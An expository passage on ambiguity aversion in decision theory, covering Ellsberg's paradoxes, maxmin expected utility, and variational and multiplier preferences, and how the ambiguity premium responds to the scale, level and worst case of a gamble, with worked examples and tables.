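# Ambiguity aversion that varies with the stakes, and caution under uncertainty about values

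## Ambiguity, the premium for avoiding it, and three meanings of "stakes"

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Decision theorists call uncertainty "risk" when the probabilities are known, as with a roulette wheel, and "ambiguity" when they are not, as with a medicine nobody has tried. Someone who dislikes ambiguity will accept a slightly lower average payoff to avoid it. Theories of ambiguity aversion disagree about whether that sacrifice should grow, shrink or stay in proportion when more is at stake.

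Many writers trace the contrast to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty". Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that Knight's point was narrower than the modern one. He asked whether a situation offers an objective basis for probabilities, such as a calculation or a record of frequencies. He thought that people without such a basis still form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability. John Maynard Keynes held, the same year, that some beliefs have no numerical probability.

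### Ellsberg's urns

The standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), uses two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Each bet names an urn and a colour, and pays $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour and nothing otherwise.

Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. Between the urns they do care: the majority would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and would also rather bet on black from Urn II than on black from Urn I. Suppose these choices reflected probabilities. Then

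p(red from II) > p(red from I) and p(black from II) > p(black from I).

Each urn contains only red and black balls, so the two left-hand terms add up to 1, and so do the two right-hand terms. Adding the inequalities gives 1 > 1, which is impossible, so no probabilities fit the choices. Differences in how people value money can't explain the choices either, because all the bets have the same two payoffs.

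A second problem of Ellsberg's uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the same as the first, except that both bets also pay on yellow. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility theory in 1954. Under this principle, a preference between two options should not depend on what they pay in circumstances where they pay the same. The favoured bets are attractive because their chances of winning are known, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow", while the chance of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

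Another of Savage's axioms, P4, requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person prefers to bet on. Ellsberg's examples do not depend on it, but some later theories drop it by design. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, describes one family of them, based on the maxim that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a person needs in a belief before acting on it. Under such a rule, a person might prefer an ambiguous event with a best-guess probability of 0.6 to a known chance of 0.5 when the prize is a dollar, but prefer the known chance when the prize is a fortune.

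Ellsberg gathered his answers informally and reported that a minority preferred the unknown urn. Later experiments found the same majority pattern with two colours, but Hill notes that with ten colours people tend to bet on the unknown urn. More recent evidence also shows that ambiguity aversion is common but not universal. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who each split many budgets among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of 1/3; the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. Ambiguity aversion was mild on average. A model with ambiguity attitudes better explained the choices of 42.9 percent of the subjects, and a model with a single fixed probability for each state better explained those of 44.8 percent.

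### Acts, profiles and the premium

Measuring the aversion takes some notation. An act is an option described by the consequence it yields in each possible state of the world; f(s) stands for the consequence of act f in state s. If u measures how good the agent finds each consequence, in units called utils, then the utility profile of f is the list

(u(f(s₁)), u(f(s₂)), …, u(f(sₙ))).

Suppose winning the $100 is worth 1 util and winning nothing is worth 0. The two states are "red comes out of Urn I" and "black comes out of Urn I". A bet on red from Urn I has the profile (1, 0), and a bet on black from Urn I has (0, 1). A bet on Urn II gives an even chance of the prize whatever happens in Urn I, so its profile is (½, ½).

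An agent can mix two acts by letting a device with known odds pick between them. The mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives the consequence of f with chance α and that of g with chance 1 − α, so its utility in state s is

α u(f(s)) + (1 − α) u(g(s)).

Mixing the two Urn I bets half and half, say by tossing a coin to choose the colour, produces the profile (½, ½) and so turns an ambiguous bet into a merely risky one. Economists usually define ambiguity aversion by this hedging effect. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) states the definition this way: if an ambiguity-averse agent is indifferent between f and g, the agent must find any mixture of them at least as good as f.

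Expected utility rules out a strict preference for such mixtures because of its independence axiom. The axiom says that if f is better than g, mixing each with the same third act in the same proportion must preserve the order. The typical subject prefers the Urn II bet, k, to each of the two Urn I bets, r and b. If k and r are each mixed half and half with b, independence requires ½k + ½b to be better than ½r + ½b, which is the same as k. If k and b are each mixed half and half with k, independence requires k to be better than ½k + ½b. These requirements contradict each other, so someone with Ellsberg's preferences must violate the axiom.

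To say how much an agent dislikes the ambiguity in an act, one needs a neutral valuation to compare with. The baseline probability p is the single best guess about the states, and under it the mean utility of the act is

μ(f) = Σ p(s) u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

The certainty equivalent c(f) is the sure consequence that the agent finds exactly as good as the act, which in symbols is

f ~ c(f).

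The ambiguity premium is the gap between the two valuations:

π(f) = μ(f) − u(c(f)).

For a bet on red from Urn I, the obvious baseline is ½, so the mean is 0.5 utils. If the least an agent would accept in exchange for the bet is a sum of money worth 0.4 utils, the agent's premium is 0.1 utils. Grant and Polak (2013), in *Mean-dispersion preferences and constant absolute uncertainty aversion*, call the corresponding quantity an uncertainty premium and build a class of preferences around it.

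### Ambiguity aversion is not risk aversion

A person who takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing is risk averse, because the gamble's certainty equivalent (the sure sum they would find equally good) is below its average payoff of $50. Expected utility theory explains this by assuming that each extra dollar matters less than the last. For example, if $0 is worth 0 utils, $40 is worth 0.5 and $100 is worth 1, the sure $40 and the gamble are equally good. This explanation applies even when all the probabilities are known.

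Ambiguity aversion is the caution that the utility function doesn't explain. Suppose the same person values $30 at 0.4 utils and finds the bet on Urn I just as good as a sure $30. That is $20 less than the bet's average payoff. Risk aversion accounts for $10 of the gap and would apply to the known urn too. The other $10 comes from not knowing the mix. The two attitudes can occur separately. A risk-averse person with no aversion to ambiguity would value both bets at $40, and someone who values every dollar equally might still pay to avoid Urn I.

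For this reason experimenters often ask people which known chance of winning they value the same as an ambiguous bet, rather than which sum of money. In *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, Baillon and Placido (2019) asked this about bets on modified Ellsberg urns to test whether ambiguity attitudes change as people become better off. The known chance can be used directly as the bet's utility, provided people follow expected utility when probabilities are given.

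### A running gamble

One small example will serve for comparing the theories. An act gains a utils in the good state and loses a utils in the bad one, and the baseline probability of the bad state is 0.1. Its profile is (a, −a) and its mean is

0.9a − 0.1a = 0.8a.

Declining the gamble yields 0 in both states. The payoffs are in utils, so they already account for risk aversion. An agent with no aversion to ambiguity accepts the gamble for every positive a, while an ambiguity-averse agent accepts as long as its premium is below 0.8a.

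Suppose an agent finds the gamble as good as a sure 0.5a, which implies a premium of 0.3a relative to the baseline. An agent with no aversion to ambiguity would value the gamble the same if they thought the bad state had probability 0.25, since 0.75a − 0.25a = 0.5a. This valuation alone therefore can't distinguish ambiguity aversion from pessimism. We can distinguish them by also asking about the mirror act, which loses a in the good state and gains a in the bad one. Ellsberg had to ask about black as well as red for the same reason. The pessimist values the mirror act at −0.5a, so their two valuations sum to zero. An agent averse to the ambiguity in both acts values the mirror act below its baseline mean of −0.8a, so their two valuations sum to less than zero. Ellsberg similarly described people as not expecting the worst, but acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their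 own best estimates.

### Three ways to raise the stakes

In ordinary speech the stakes of the running gamble could go up in at least three ways.

Scale, a, is the factor that multiplies all gains and losses. Raising a from 1 to 10 changes the profile from (1, −1) to (10, −10) and the mean from 0.8 to 8.

Level is how well off the agent is in every state. Adding k utils everywhere gives (a + k, −a + k), which raises the level but leaves the difference between the good and the bad state at 2a. A higher level means more safety. When people say that someone "cannot afford to lose", they are thinking of a fall in level.

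"Stakes" can mean how bad the act's worst consequence could be. If the payoffs change from (1, −1) to (2, −10), the mean is still 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, but the loss in the bad state is ten times as large.

| Change to the gamble with a = 1 | Good state | Bad state | Baseline mean | Gap between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Scale times 10 | 10 | −10 | 8 | 20 |
| Level up by 20 | 21 | 19 | 20.8 | 2 |
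| Worse worst consequence, same mean | 2 | −10 | 0.8 | 12 |
| Scale times 10, level up by 20 | 30 | 10 | 28 | 20 |
| Scale divided by 10, level down by 20 | −19.9 | −20.1 | −19.92 | 0.2 |

The last two rows show that the senses of "stakes" can rank the same gambles differently. A gamble ten times as large, taken from a comfortable position, has a better worst consequence than the original, while a trivial gamble taken from a desperate position has a far worse one. A rule that makes the agent "more cautious at high stakes" could treat either as the high-stakes case.

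With only two states, making the worst consequence worse is always equivalent to some combination of multiplying the gamble and shifting it uniformly. For example, (2, −10) is the original gamble multiplied by 6 and lowered by 4. This is not true with three states. Suppose we split the bad state into an ordinary setback and a disaster, so that the original profile becomes (1, −1, −1), and then lower the disaster's value to −100. No combination of multiplication and uniform shift turns (1, −1, −1) into (1, −1, −100), because both operations keep equal entries equal. A theory's treatment of scale and level therefore may not settle how it responds to catastrophic outcomes.

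Two details of measurement cause much confusion. One is the point from which utilities are scaled. In the running gamble that point is the status quo, so halving the scale of (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5). Baillon and Placido define relative ambiguity aversion by mixing an act with the worst possible outcome, which amounts to scaling from that outcome. If it is −100 utils, mixing it evenly with (1, −1) gives (−49.5, −50.5). The gap between the states halves as before, but the agent is much worse off in both.

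It also matters whether "better off" refers to utils or to money. *Ambiguity aversion and wealth effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) examines how ambiguity attitudes change as a person becomes richer. For a risk-averse person, this is different from how they change with the level of utils. Take the exponential utility function u(x) = −e^(−ρx), with ρ > 0, under which aversion to risk is the same at every level of wealth. An extra W dollars in every state multiplies every utility by e^(−ρW), so a change in the level of wealth changes the scale of utils. Results about changes in wealth therefore can't be applied to changes in utils, or vice versa, without knowing the person's attitude to risk.

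Maxmin expected utility, the best-known rule for ambiguity, values an act by its lowest expected utility over a fixed set of probabilities. Its premium on the running gamble is proportional to a and does not depend on level. Under other rules, the premium responds to scale, to level or to the worst consequence, depending on the rule.

### Deciding for someone else

The choice matters most when the person deciding does not bear the consequences. Hill points to public decisions such as climate policy, where experts supply the judgements of fact and society or its representatives supply the values. Someone acting for others may be unsure about their values as well as the facts. For example, a woman who manages her elderly father's affairs may have to decide whether to sell his house when she cannot ask him what he wants. The states of the world are now different accounts of what he cares about.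 In the good state the sale pleases him, and in the bad state, to which she gives a probability of 0.1, it grieves him just as much.

"Be careful when the stakes are high" gives her very little guidance. If her caution depends on scale, she readily sells his old bicycle but not his house. If it depends on his level of well-being, she may sell the house when he is otherwise content and refuse when he is not, even though the sale would matter equally to him in both cases. If it depends on the worst consequence, she gives less weight to the pleasure or regret he would probably feel than to whether the sale would be a disaster for him on any account she takes seriously.

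## Maxmin expected utility: one set of probabilities for every decision

We can represent someone who doesn't know the probabilities with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Gilboa and Schmeidler built a theory of choice on this idea in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; published in a journal in 1989). They suggest that Ellsberg's subjects know too little about the unknown urn to settle on one probability, so they consider several and, because they dislike the uncertainty, judge each bet by the probability that is worst for it.

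If C is the set of probabilities, the value of an act f is

V(f) = min over q in C of Σ q(s) u(f(s)).

The agent works out the expected utility of each act f under every probability q in C, then chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. Suppose someone thinks the share of red balls in Urn I could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet on red is worth 0.4 utils to them, because red might make up only 0.4 of the balls. A bet on black is also worth 0.4, because red might make up 0.6. Either bet on Urn II is worth 0.5, so they prefer Urn II for both colours. The maxmin rule fits these choices because different members of C can determine the values of different bets. If C has only one member, the rule is the same as expected utility.

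*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) traces similar, earlier rules to a 1951 proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald had recommended a related worst-case criterion for experimenters who have no prior distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler contributed a set of axioms that identify the people whose choices fit the rule.

### Certainty independence

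Ellsberg's subjects violate the independence axiom because some mixtures are hedges. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore kept the axiom only for mixtures with a constant act, meaning one that gives the same consequence in every state. Their axiom, certainty independence, requires that for all acts f and g, every constant act h and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h,

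where ≻ stands for "is strictly preferred to". In words, diluting two acts in the same proportion with the same sure thing never changes which of them the agent prefers. A sure thing pays the same whatever happens, so it can't offset a bad result in one state with a good result in another. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a sure thing more easily than a mixture with another uncertain act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

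The other axioms are more familiar. The agent can rank all acts consistently, small changes in mixing proportions do not make the ranking jump, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The agent also has the preference for mixtures that defines ambiguity aversion. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when they follow the maxmin rule for some utility function u and some closed, convex set C. Unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, only one set C fits their choices.

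### Multiplying and adding

Let t·f be an act whose utilities are t times those of f, and let f + k be an act that gives k more utils than f in every state. For any positive t and any k, the maxmin rule gives

V(t·f) = t V(f) and V(f + k) = V(f) + k.

Both equations follow from the formula. Multiplying a profile by t multiplies its expected utility under every q in C by t, so the minimum is also multiplied by t. Because the probabilities in each q sum to 1, adding k in every state adds k to the expected utility under every q, and therefore to the minimum.

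Gilboa and Schmeidler needed to derive the same equations from the axioms, before they had a set C to work with. They did it in two steps:

1. Set the zero of the utility scale so that some sure consequence z has utility 0, and let c be the certainty equivalent of f, so that u(c) = V(f). The agent is indifferent between f and c. By certainty independence, they are also indifferent between tf + (1 − t)z and tc + (1 − t)z for any t below 1. The profile of the f mixture is t times that of f, while the c mixture has a sure utility of t V(f). Hence V(t·f) = t V(f). For t above 1, run the argument backwards from the larger act.
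2. Take an act with twice the profile of f. By step 1, its certainty equivalent has utility 2V(f). Mix the act half and half with a sure consequence worth 2k, and the profile is that of f + k. Mix the certainty equivalent with the same consequence, and the result is a sure V(f) + k. The agent must be indifferent between these mixtures, so V(f + k) = V(f) + k.

Both steps rely on certainty independence, not on aversion to ambiguity, so they would also hold for an agent who enjoyed ambiguity.

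The mean μ(f) also grows by a factor of t or by k, so the ambiguity premium π(f) = μ(f) − V(f) satisfies

π(t·f) = t π(f) and π(f + k) = π(f).

The premium is exactly proportional to scale and doesn't depend on level. Baillon and Placido illustrate this with an urn that holds ten red balls and ten that are yellow or green. Suppose an agent thinks that between three and seven balls are yellow. The chance of winning a bet on yellow is then between 0.15 and 0.35, so the agent values the bet like a known chance of 0.15. If red also wins, every possible chance rises by 0.5, and the value rises to 0.65. Removing the red balls instead doubles every possible chance, and the value doubles to 0.30. With a baseline of five yellow balls, the premium is 0.10 in the original bet, 0.10 when red also wins, and 0.20 when the red balls are removed.

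Economists describe this agent as having constant ambiguity aversion, although the premium the agent gives up to avoid ambiguity can vary. Constant absolute ambiguity aversion means that the premium stays the same when the level changes, and constant relative ambiguity aversion means that it stays the same share of the prospect when the scale changes. Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, note that certainty independence is equivalent to having both. An agent with both will give up 1,000 times as many utils to avoid the ambiguity in a gamble 1,000 times as large.

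Someone could accept one kind of constancy without the other. Gilboa and Marinacci give an equivalent form of the axiom that separates the two: if αf + (1 − α)h is at least as good as αg + (1 − α)h, then βf + (1 − β)j must be at least as good as βg + (1 − β)j, for any sure things h and j and any positive weights α and β. Replacing h with j alone changes only the level, while replacing α with β changes the scale. They find the requirement about weights harder to accept. With a weight near 1, the agent is choosing between two acts that are about as uncertain as f and g, and with a weight near 0, between two that are almost sure things. A person might reasonably care about ambiguity in the first choice and ignore it in the second.

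### The running gamble at every scale

If the bad state has probability b, the expected utility of the running gamble is (1 − b)a − ba = (1 − 2b)a. This falls as b rises, so the highest probability that C allows for the bad state determines the gamble's value. The table compares two agents with a baseline of 0.1, one for whom that highest probability is 0.4 and one for whom it is 0.6.

| Scale a | Baseline mean | Value, bad state at most 0.4 | Premium | Value, bad state at most 0.6 | Premium |
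|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 600 | −200 | 1,000 |

Declining is worth 0. The agent who allows at most 0.4 accepts the gamble at every scale, and the agent who allows 0.6 refuses it at every scale. Because V(a·f) = a V(f) has the same sign for every positive a, no agent with a fixed set can accept the gamble for 1 util and refuse it for 1,000. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, considers this pattern of choice reasonable and describes a regional governor who shows it.

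Making the agent better off doesn't change their choice either. With 20 extra utils in every state, the agent who allows at most 0.4 values the gamble at 20.2 and declining at 20, so they still accept by a margin of 0.2.

Making the worst consequence worse can change the decision. When the gamble's payoffs are (2, −10), the baseline mean is still 0.8, but the agent who allows a probability of at most 0.4 for the bad state values the gamble at 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8 and refuses it. The set of probabilities is the same, but the gap between the good and bad states has grown from 2 utils to 12, and the premium has grown in proportion, from 0.6 to 3.6.

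### Other rules with the same property

Several well-known alternatives to maxmin also satisfy certainty independence, so they can't produce the mixed pattern either. One is Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility, which replaces the probability with a capacity. A capacity gives each event a weight, but the weights need not add up as probabilities do. For an act with two possible results, the better result gets the capacity of the event that produces it, and the worse result gets one minus that capacity. If the good state has capacity 0.6 and the bad state 0.05, the running gamble is worth 0.6a − 0.4a = 0.2a.

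This equals the maxmin value when the bad state's probability lies between 0.05 and 0.4. In general, an ambiguity-averse Choquet agent is also a maxmin agent, whose set C contains every probability that gives each event at least its capacity. But not every maxmin agent is a Choquet agent. For example, Gilboa and Marinacci point out that if someone knows only that one state is at least twice as likely as another, no capacity can represent the resulting set of probabilities.

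Alpha-maxmin expected utility takes a weighted average of an act's lowest and highest expected utilities over C. If the bad state's probability ranges from 0.05 to 0.6 across C, the running gamble's expected utility ranges from −0.2a to 0.9a. An agent who gives the two extremes equal weight values the gamble at 0.35a and accepts it at every scale, while a maxmin agent with the same set would refuse it.

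Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, studied a class that contains all of these rules. They kept certainty independence and dropped the requirement that the agent dislike ambiguity. They call the resulting preferences invariant biseparable, and show that any such agent values an ambiguous act at

w(f) × (lowest expected utility over C) + (1 − w(f)) × (highest expected utility over C),

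where the weight w(f) is between 0 and 1 and may differ from act to act. This looks flexible enough to allow more caution at larger scales, but it isn't. The weight must be the same for any two acts when the expected utilities of one, across C, are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. The running gamble for 1 util and the same gamble for 1,000 are related in this way.

### Should the set stay fixed?

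The best argument for keeping C constant is that it represents what the agent does not know, which stays the same when the stakes rise. Raising the prize for an Ellsberg bet from $100 to $100,000 does not change what the agent knows about the balls in the urn. An agent whose highest probability for the bad state was 0.4 for a small gamble and 0.6 for a large one would seem to hold two opinions about the same event. Hill notes that standard decision theory does not allow agents to adjust their beliefs to suit the decision.

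Ghirardato and colleagues make this reading of C more precise. They call f unambiguously preferred to g if the agent still prefers f after mixing both acts with any third act in any proportion, so the preference does not depend on hedging. This happens exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every probability in C. They therefore interpret C as the scenarios the agent considers possible, and a larger C as more perceived ambiguity. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler use one set of probabilities to define two standards of choice. Choosing f over g is objectively rational if f does at least as well under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if f's lowest expected utility is at least as high as g's.

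Constancy also keeps beliefs separate from the units of utility. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change how well it fits a person's choices. Ghirardato and colleagues show that the rule for combining utilities stays the same after such a change only if certainty independence holds. Without it, an instruction such as "widen the set above 100 utils" has no meaning until someone fixes the size of a util. Gilboa and Marinacci similarly suggest viewing a mixture with a constant as a change in the unit of measurement. The analogy is limited, because rewriting utilities in new units leaves the agent facing the same choice, while multiplying a gamble by 1,000 changes how much they could lose.

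The most common objection to maxmin is that it is too cautious, especially when the set C is wide. If C contains every possible probability, the value of an act is the utility of its worst consequence, so the agent refuses a gamble that either gains a million utils or loses one. Gilboa and Marinacci acknowledge that the rule can seem "almost paranoid", as if nature chose the probabilities to harm the agent. Ghirardato and colleagues show that no invariant biseparable agent with the same C gives any act a lower value than a maxmin agent does.

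Gilboa and Marinacci reply that C need not contain every probability the evidence allows. The axioms concern only choices, and C is whatever set fits those choices. Someone who bets on a coin as if heads had probability 0.5 may know that the coin is fair, or may know nothing about it and not mind the ambiguity. Similarly, the evidence might allow any probability up to 0.9 for the bad state in the running gamble, while the agent accepts the gamble, acting on a set whose highest probability for that state is 0.4.

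This reply makes maxmin less extreme, but it weakens the argument for a fixed set. If C reflects the agent's dislike of ambiguity as well as their information, unchanged information doesn't show that C should stay fixed. Narrowing the set also makes the agent less cautious at every scale. If they narrow it until they accept the running gamble for 1 util, they must also accept it for a million utils.

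## Mean-dispersion preferences: the premium ignores level but can vary with scale

An agent who accepts the running gamble for 1 util and refuses it for 1,000 must violate certainty independence, but can still keep part of it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, compare the axiom with a weaker one, weak certainty independence, which lets the sure thing in a mixture change but not the weight. For all acts f and g, sure things x and y, and weights α strictly between 0 and 1,

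if αf + (1 − α)x ≿ αg + (1 − α)x, then αf + (1 − α)y ≿ αg + (1 − α)y,

where ≿ stands for "is at least as good as". The weight α stays fixed, so the axiom places no restriction on how the agent responds to scale.

### The mean minus a measure of spread

Grant and Polak study preferences that take the form

V(f) = μ(f) − ρ(d),

where μ(f) is the mean utility under the baseline probability and d lists how far the utility in each state lies from that mean. In the running gamble the mean is 0.8a, so the deviations are 0.2a in the good state and −1.8a in the bad one. The function ρ turns the deviations into a single number, and ρ(0) = 0. A sure thing has no deviations, so its value is just its utility. The certainty equivalent of f therefore has utility V(f), and the ambiguity premium is

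π(f) = μ(f) − V(f) = ρ(d).

Adding k utils in every state raises the mean by k and leaves every deviation unchanged, so the premium stays the same. Weak certainty independence also implies this result. Let c be the certainty equivalent of f, and take an act with twice the utilities of f and a sure consequence with twice the utility of c. Mixing each half and half with a sure consequence worth 0 gives the utilities of f and c, so the agent is indifferent between the mixtures. By the axiom, the agent remains indifferent when a consequence worth 2k replaces the one worth 0. This replacement adds k to the utilities of both mixtures, so V(f + k) = V(f) + k. The proof is shorter than the one for maxmin and does not assume that value is proportional to scale.

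Any profile f is its mean μ(f) plus its deviations d. The mean is the same in every state, so V(f) = μ(f) + V(d), which gives the representation with ρ(d) = −V(d).

Agents in Grant and Polak's class do not tolerate more spread when their average prospects are better, although the name "mean-dispersion" can suggest that they do. The mean enters the formula only by addition, so an agent close to ruin gives up exactly as many utils to avoid a given spread as one who is secure. Chambers, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *A Two-Parameter Model of Dispersion Aversion*, consider this restrictive and let the premium vary with the mean, but the resulting preferences no longer fit Grant and Polak's formula.

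### A fixed cost for each alternative probability

The largest well-known family in the class comes from Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*. Their variational preferences value an act by

V(f) = min over q of [Σ q(s) u(f(s)) + c(q)],

where q ranges over all probabilities and c(q) is a cost in utils. The cost is never negative, is zero for at least one probability, and can be infinite. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the formula as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, who wants to lower the agent's expected utility but has to pay c(q) to use the probability q.

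Maxmin is the special case where every probability in the set C costs nothing and every other probability has an infinite cost. If only the baseline is free and everything else has an infinite cost, the agent follows expected utility. For variational preferences in general,

ρ(d) = max over q of [−Σ q(s) d(s) − c(q)].

The first term in the brackets is how far the act's expected utility falls below the mean if q is correct. The premium is the largest value, across all q, of this shortfall minus the cost. It can't be negative as long as the baseline has zero cost.

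Suppose an agent's baseline probability for the bad state in the running gamble is 0.1, and the only alternative they consider is 0.6, with a penalty of 5 utils. The gamble is worth whichever is lower, 0.8*a* or −0.2*a* + 5. For *a* = 1 these are 0.8 and 4.8, so the alternative makes no difference and the premium is zero. For *a* = 10 they are 8 and 3, so the premium is 5. For *a* = 100 they are 80 and −15, so the agent refuses the gamble, as they do whenever *a* is above 25. The premium changes with scale because switching to the alternative lowers expected utility by *a* utils, while the penalty is always 5.

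The same reasoning applies to any act f and any positive scale factor t. Multiplying f by t multiplies each shortfall by t and leaves each cost unchanged. Dividing the premium by t gives

π(t·f) / t = max over q of [−Σ q(s) d(s) − c(q)/t].

As t rises, c(q)/t falls or stays the same for every q, so the premium as a share of the gamble can rise but never fall. Under maxmin the share stays constant, because every cost is zero or infinite and dividing by t changes neither. At very small scales a variational agent behaves almost like a maxmin agent whose set contains only the zero-cost probabilities, and at very large scales almost like one whose set contains every probability with a finite cost.

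In these models, scaling utilities from the status quo gives the same premium as scaling them from the worst possible outcome, because the resulting profiles differ only in level and the premium does not depend on level. Variational preferences therefore combine constant absolute ambiguity aversion with constant or increasing relative ambiguity aversion.

Some agents might instead want to become proportionally less cautious as gambles grow. Maccheroni and colleagues' theorem rules this out for a wide class of agents. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues restate it, an agent has variational preferences exactly when they satisfy weak certainty independence, the preference for mixtures, and the standard axioms on ranking, continuity and dominance. An agent who satisfies the standard axioms and wants a premium that shrinks as a share of the gamble's scale must therefore either let the premium depend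 on level or sometimes dislike hedging.

### Multiplier preferences and the threshold of 22

In 2001 the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a specific cost for decision makers who have a best-guess model but can't fully trust it, for example because the data do not distinguish it from similar models. The cost is c(q) = θR(q‖p), where p is the baseline and

R(q‖p) = Σ q(s) ln(q(s)/p(s))

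is the relative entropy, a measure of how far q is from p. The parameter θ, in utils, expresses trust in the baseline, and an agent with infinite θ follows expected utility. With θ = 10, raising the probability of the bad state from 0.1 to 0.2 costs 0.44 utils, raising it to 0.4 costs 3.1, and raising it to 0.9 costs 17.6.

These multiplier preferences have a simpler formula, which Strzalecki uses to characterise them:

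V(f) = −θ ln Σ p(s) exp(−u(f(s))/θ).

To see why, let Z be the sum in this formula, and let q* be the probability that gives each state the weight p(s) exp(−u(f(s))/θ)/Z. Substituting q* into the definition of relative entropy shows that, for every q,

Σ q(s) u(f(s)) + θR(q‖p) = −θ ln Z + θR(q‖q*).

Relative entropy is zero when its two arguments are equal and positive otherwise, so the left side is smallest at q = q*, where it equals −θ ln Z. Compared with the baseline, q* gives more weight to states with low utility, and the shift grows as utility differences increase relative to θ.

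For the running gamble with θ = 10, the formula becomes

V = −10 ln(0.9e^(−a/10) + 0.1e^(a/10)).

| Scale a | Baseline mean | Probability of bad state under q* | Expected utility under q* | Cost of q* | Value | Premium as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 4.08 | 5.06 | 37% |
| 21.97 | 17.58 | 0.90 | −17.58 | 17.58 | 0 | 100% |
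| 100 | 80 | almost 1 | −100 | 23.03 | −76.97 | 196% |

The agent accepts the gamble when a is below 10 ln 9, about 22, and refuses it above that. To find the threshold, write x for e^(a/10) and set the expression inside the logarithm equal to 1. This gives x² − 10x + 9 = 0, which has roots x = 1, where there is no gamble, and x = 9, which gives the threshold. If the agent could choose the gamble's size, they would choose a = 10 ln 3, about 11, where its value peaks at 5.1.

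More generally, if the bad state has baseline probability b below ½, the threshold is θ ln((1 − b)/b). This threshold is measured in utils, so it has meaning only relative to θ. Strzalecki points out that θ must change with the unit of utility, just as a coefficient of risk aversion must change when someone switches from dollars to cents.

The level of the payoffs doesn't affect these choices. With 20 extra utils in every state, the gamble for 10 utils is worth 25.06 and its premium is still 2.94. A worse worst consequence can change the choice, because the premium grows more than in proportion to the gap between the states. When the payoffs change from (1, −1) to (2, −10), the gap grows sixfold, while the premium grows from 0.02 to 0.89. The premium is now slightly larger than the mean, which is still 0.8, so the agent refuses.

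The threshold comes from the fixed penalty per unit of distance, not from the use of relative entropy. Hansen and Sargent also proposed constraint preferences, a maxmin rule in which the agent considers only probabilities within a maximum relative entropy of the baseline. If that maximum is 0.311, the bad state's probability can be as high as 0.4, and the agent accepts the running gamble at every scale.

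*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* combines the two ideas in a later variational rule. The agent has a set of models they take seriously, and the penalty on any other probability depends on its distance from the nearest model in the set. Suppose the serious models put the probability of the bad state anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, and the penalty outside that range is again 10 times the relative entropy. The agent then accepts the running gamble only when the stakes are below 10 ln 1.5, about 4 utils.

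The exponential formula makes the agent extremely cautious about large gains. Suppose a bet on red from Urn I has a baseline of ½ and a prize worth x utils. With θ = 10, its value is −10 ln(½ + ½e^(−x/10)), which never exceeds 10 ln 2, or about 6.9 utils, however large x is. The agent would therefore prefer a sure 7 utils to a bet on the unknown urn with a prize of a million utils. The ceiling is θ ln 2, so it rises in proportion to θ.

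### Siniscalchi's adjustments

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Vector Expected Utility and Attitudes Toward Variation*, starts from the baseline mean and adjusts it according to the sources of ambiguity to which an act is exposed. A list of numbers ζ, one for each state and with a baseline mean of zero, represents each source. The value of an act is

V(f) = μ(f) + A(e₁, e₂, …), where eᵢ = Σ p(s) ζᵢ(s) u(f(s)).

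Each eᵢ is the covariance between the act's utilities and one source, ζᵢ, and the function A maps these exposures to an adjustment. Because every ζᵢ averages to zero, adding k utils in every state leaves the exposures unchanged, so the premium, −A, does not depend on the level of utility.

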